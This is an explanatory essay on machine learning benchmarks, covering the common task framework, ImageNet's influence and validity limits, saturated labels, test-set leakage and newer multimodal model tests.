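Shared benchmarks follow the common task framework, in which everyone works on the same task and a referee scores the entries on hidden test data. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the framework to DARPA, the American defence research agency, which adopted it in the late 1980s. Researchers had promised far more than they delivered. In 1966, for example, a DARPA-funded group asked students to build a significant part of a visual system in one summer. The agency needed a way to tell whether the work it funded was making progress.

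In *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), the statistician David Donoho calls this framework, combined with a focus on prediction, the "secret sauce" of machine learning. He argues that it is a crucial, underappreciated reason predictive models have succeeded, and that machine learning has done well mainly in fields that applied the framework systematically.

The events of 2012 fit this view. AlexNet beat its rivals by a wide margin on a test they had also entered, so they could hardly dismiss the result, and most soon switched to similar networks. Later techniques spread the same way. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, researchers adopted dropout and batch normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range, because both improved ImageNet scores.

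Critics think that benchmarks also narrow research. A benchmark of single photographs, for example, can't measure the value of a method that needs several pictures of the same object. Koch and colleagues (2021) found in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* that researchers were concentrating on a small number of datasets. Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote *The Ladder* and *ImageNot*, lists another objection in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), which is that competition encourages people to game the test. He still defends benchmarks as a way to rank models.

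*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) objects to researchers presenting a few influential benchmarks as milestones towards general intelligence, because each consists of a particular dataset and task. The objection applies even if a benchmark ranks models perfectly, since a model can lead on 1,000 ImageNet categories without being the best at seeing in general.

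None of this shows whether shared benchmarks made research faster, because nobody can compare the field with one that developed without them. In the same years, graphics processors became faster, the web supplied more pictures, and more people and money entered the field. ImageNet was also both a benchmark and a training set, so AlexNet might have needed its million labelled pictures but not its yearly competition.

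Donoho's comparison between fields has a similar weakness. Common tasks are easiest to set up where data is plentiful and answers are easy to score, and machine learning would probably do well there anyway. A proper test would assign shared datasets and competitions to some research problems at random, then compare progress on those problems with progress on the rest. Even then, ideas would spread between the two groups and blur the comparison.

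The evidence supports the smaller claim that shared tests helped researchers recognise and adopt better methods quickly. Experiments with ImageNot suggest that another large dataset with different pictures could have helped in the same way as ImageNet.

### What must hold before a score supports a claim

Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow their approach from psychological testing, where a score on a set of puzzles counts as evidence of intelligence only under further assumptions. They list similar assumptions for benchmarks, and more of these have to hold when a score is used to support a broader claim.

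| Claim about a model | What has to be true | Evidence for ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| It will do as well on more pictures of the same kind | The test set is large, independent of the model and a random sample of such pictures | Good, apart from years of reuse |
| It will do as well on other benchmarks | Results stay similar with other pictures, tasks and scoring rules | Poor for scores, better for rankings |
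| It is good at image classification in general | The task, categories and scoring rule reflect what people mean by image classification | Mixed, mainly because each picture has one label |
| People should use it for a particular purpose | The score reflects its usefulness, and it is fair to different groups and does no wider harm | ImageNet accuracy measures none of this |

The third claim can fail because of the scoring rule alone. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the example of a picture labelled "miniature schnauzer". Under the top-5 rule, a model is right if it guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan, but wrong if it guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, a terrier, a mailbox and a street sign, even though all five of those guesses would be plausible for a dog sitting in a street.

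Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet can be used to judge which models are better, but not to predict how often a model will be right outside ImageNet. That conclusion is reasonable for web photographs but, given the results from Fang's team, too strong for medical and satellite pictures.

### Saturated scores and leaked test pictures

ImageNet's original labels can no longer reliably distinguish between the best models. According to the labels that Volkov's team published in 2026, a model that always named an object in the picture would match at most 88% of the original labels. Google's largest vision transformer matched more than 90% of them in 2021, so it must have reproduced some of their errors. Beyer and colleagues warned in 2020 that the original labels might be nearing the end of their usefulness.

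A near-perfect score is harder to reach on COCO because models get more credit for more precise outlines. But annotators drew the reference outlines inexactly, so a model that leads by one or two points may only be better at imitating their habits.

Models trained on web pictures may also have been trained on the test pictures. ImageNet and COCO took their pictures from public websites, so a large crawl can easily collect the same ones, and a caption beside one may reveal the answer. DataComp removed near copies of test pictures from its pool, but most companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't check whether they did the same.

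How much leaked test pictures change a score depends on how many leaked. If a model has memorised 5% of the test set and gets 80% of the rest right, it scores 81%, one point too high. The near copies of COCO pictures in JFT-300M hardly affected detection scores, but they came without COCO's bounding boxes. A leaked picture labelled with its category would probably help a classifier more.

Much attention has moved to tests of multimodal language models. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025) describes a shift from asking what is in a picture to asking why something is happening, such as why a person looks surprised. GQA and Visual Commonsense Reasoning were early examples of this shift. Later tests such as MMMU and MMBench cover a wider range of questions that combine pictures and text.

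These tests have the same problems as ImageNet. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj report that models such as Gemini 3 Pro are quickly saturating them, and that many of the questions come from exams, textbooks and websites that may be in the training data. Older benchmarks hid their test labels to prevent leaks. Researchers now often look for leaks afterwards, for example by searching training text for passages that match the questions. A text search can miss a test photograph that appears in the training data with different text.

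Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj recommend tests that keep changing. On Dynabench, for instance, people continually write new examples that current models get wrong. These examples can't have been in an older model's training data, but they make scores from different dates hard to compare, as VOC's organisers found when they replaced all their pictures every year. Benchmark builders can make scores easier to compare by running a few old models on each new version.

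Testing a model with questions about pictures doesn't replace every older test. A model can correctly answer why someone looks surprised and still draw a poor box around a bicycle, so anyone who needs a detector has to test it on pictures whose objects are already marked with boxes.
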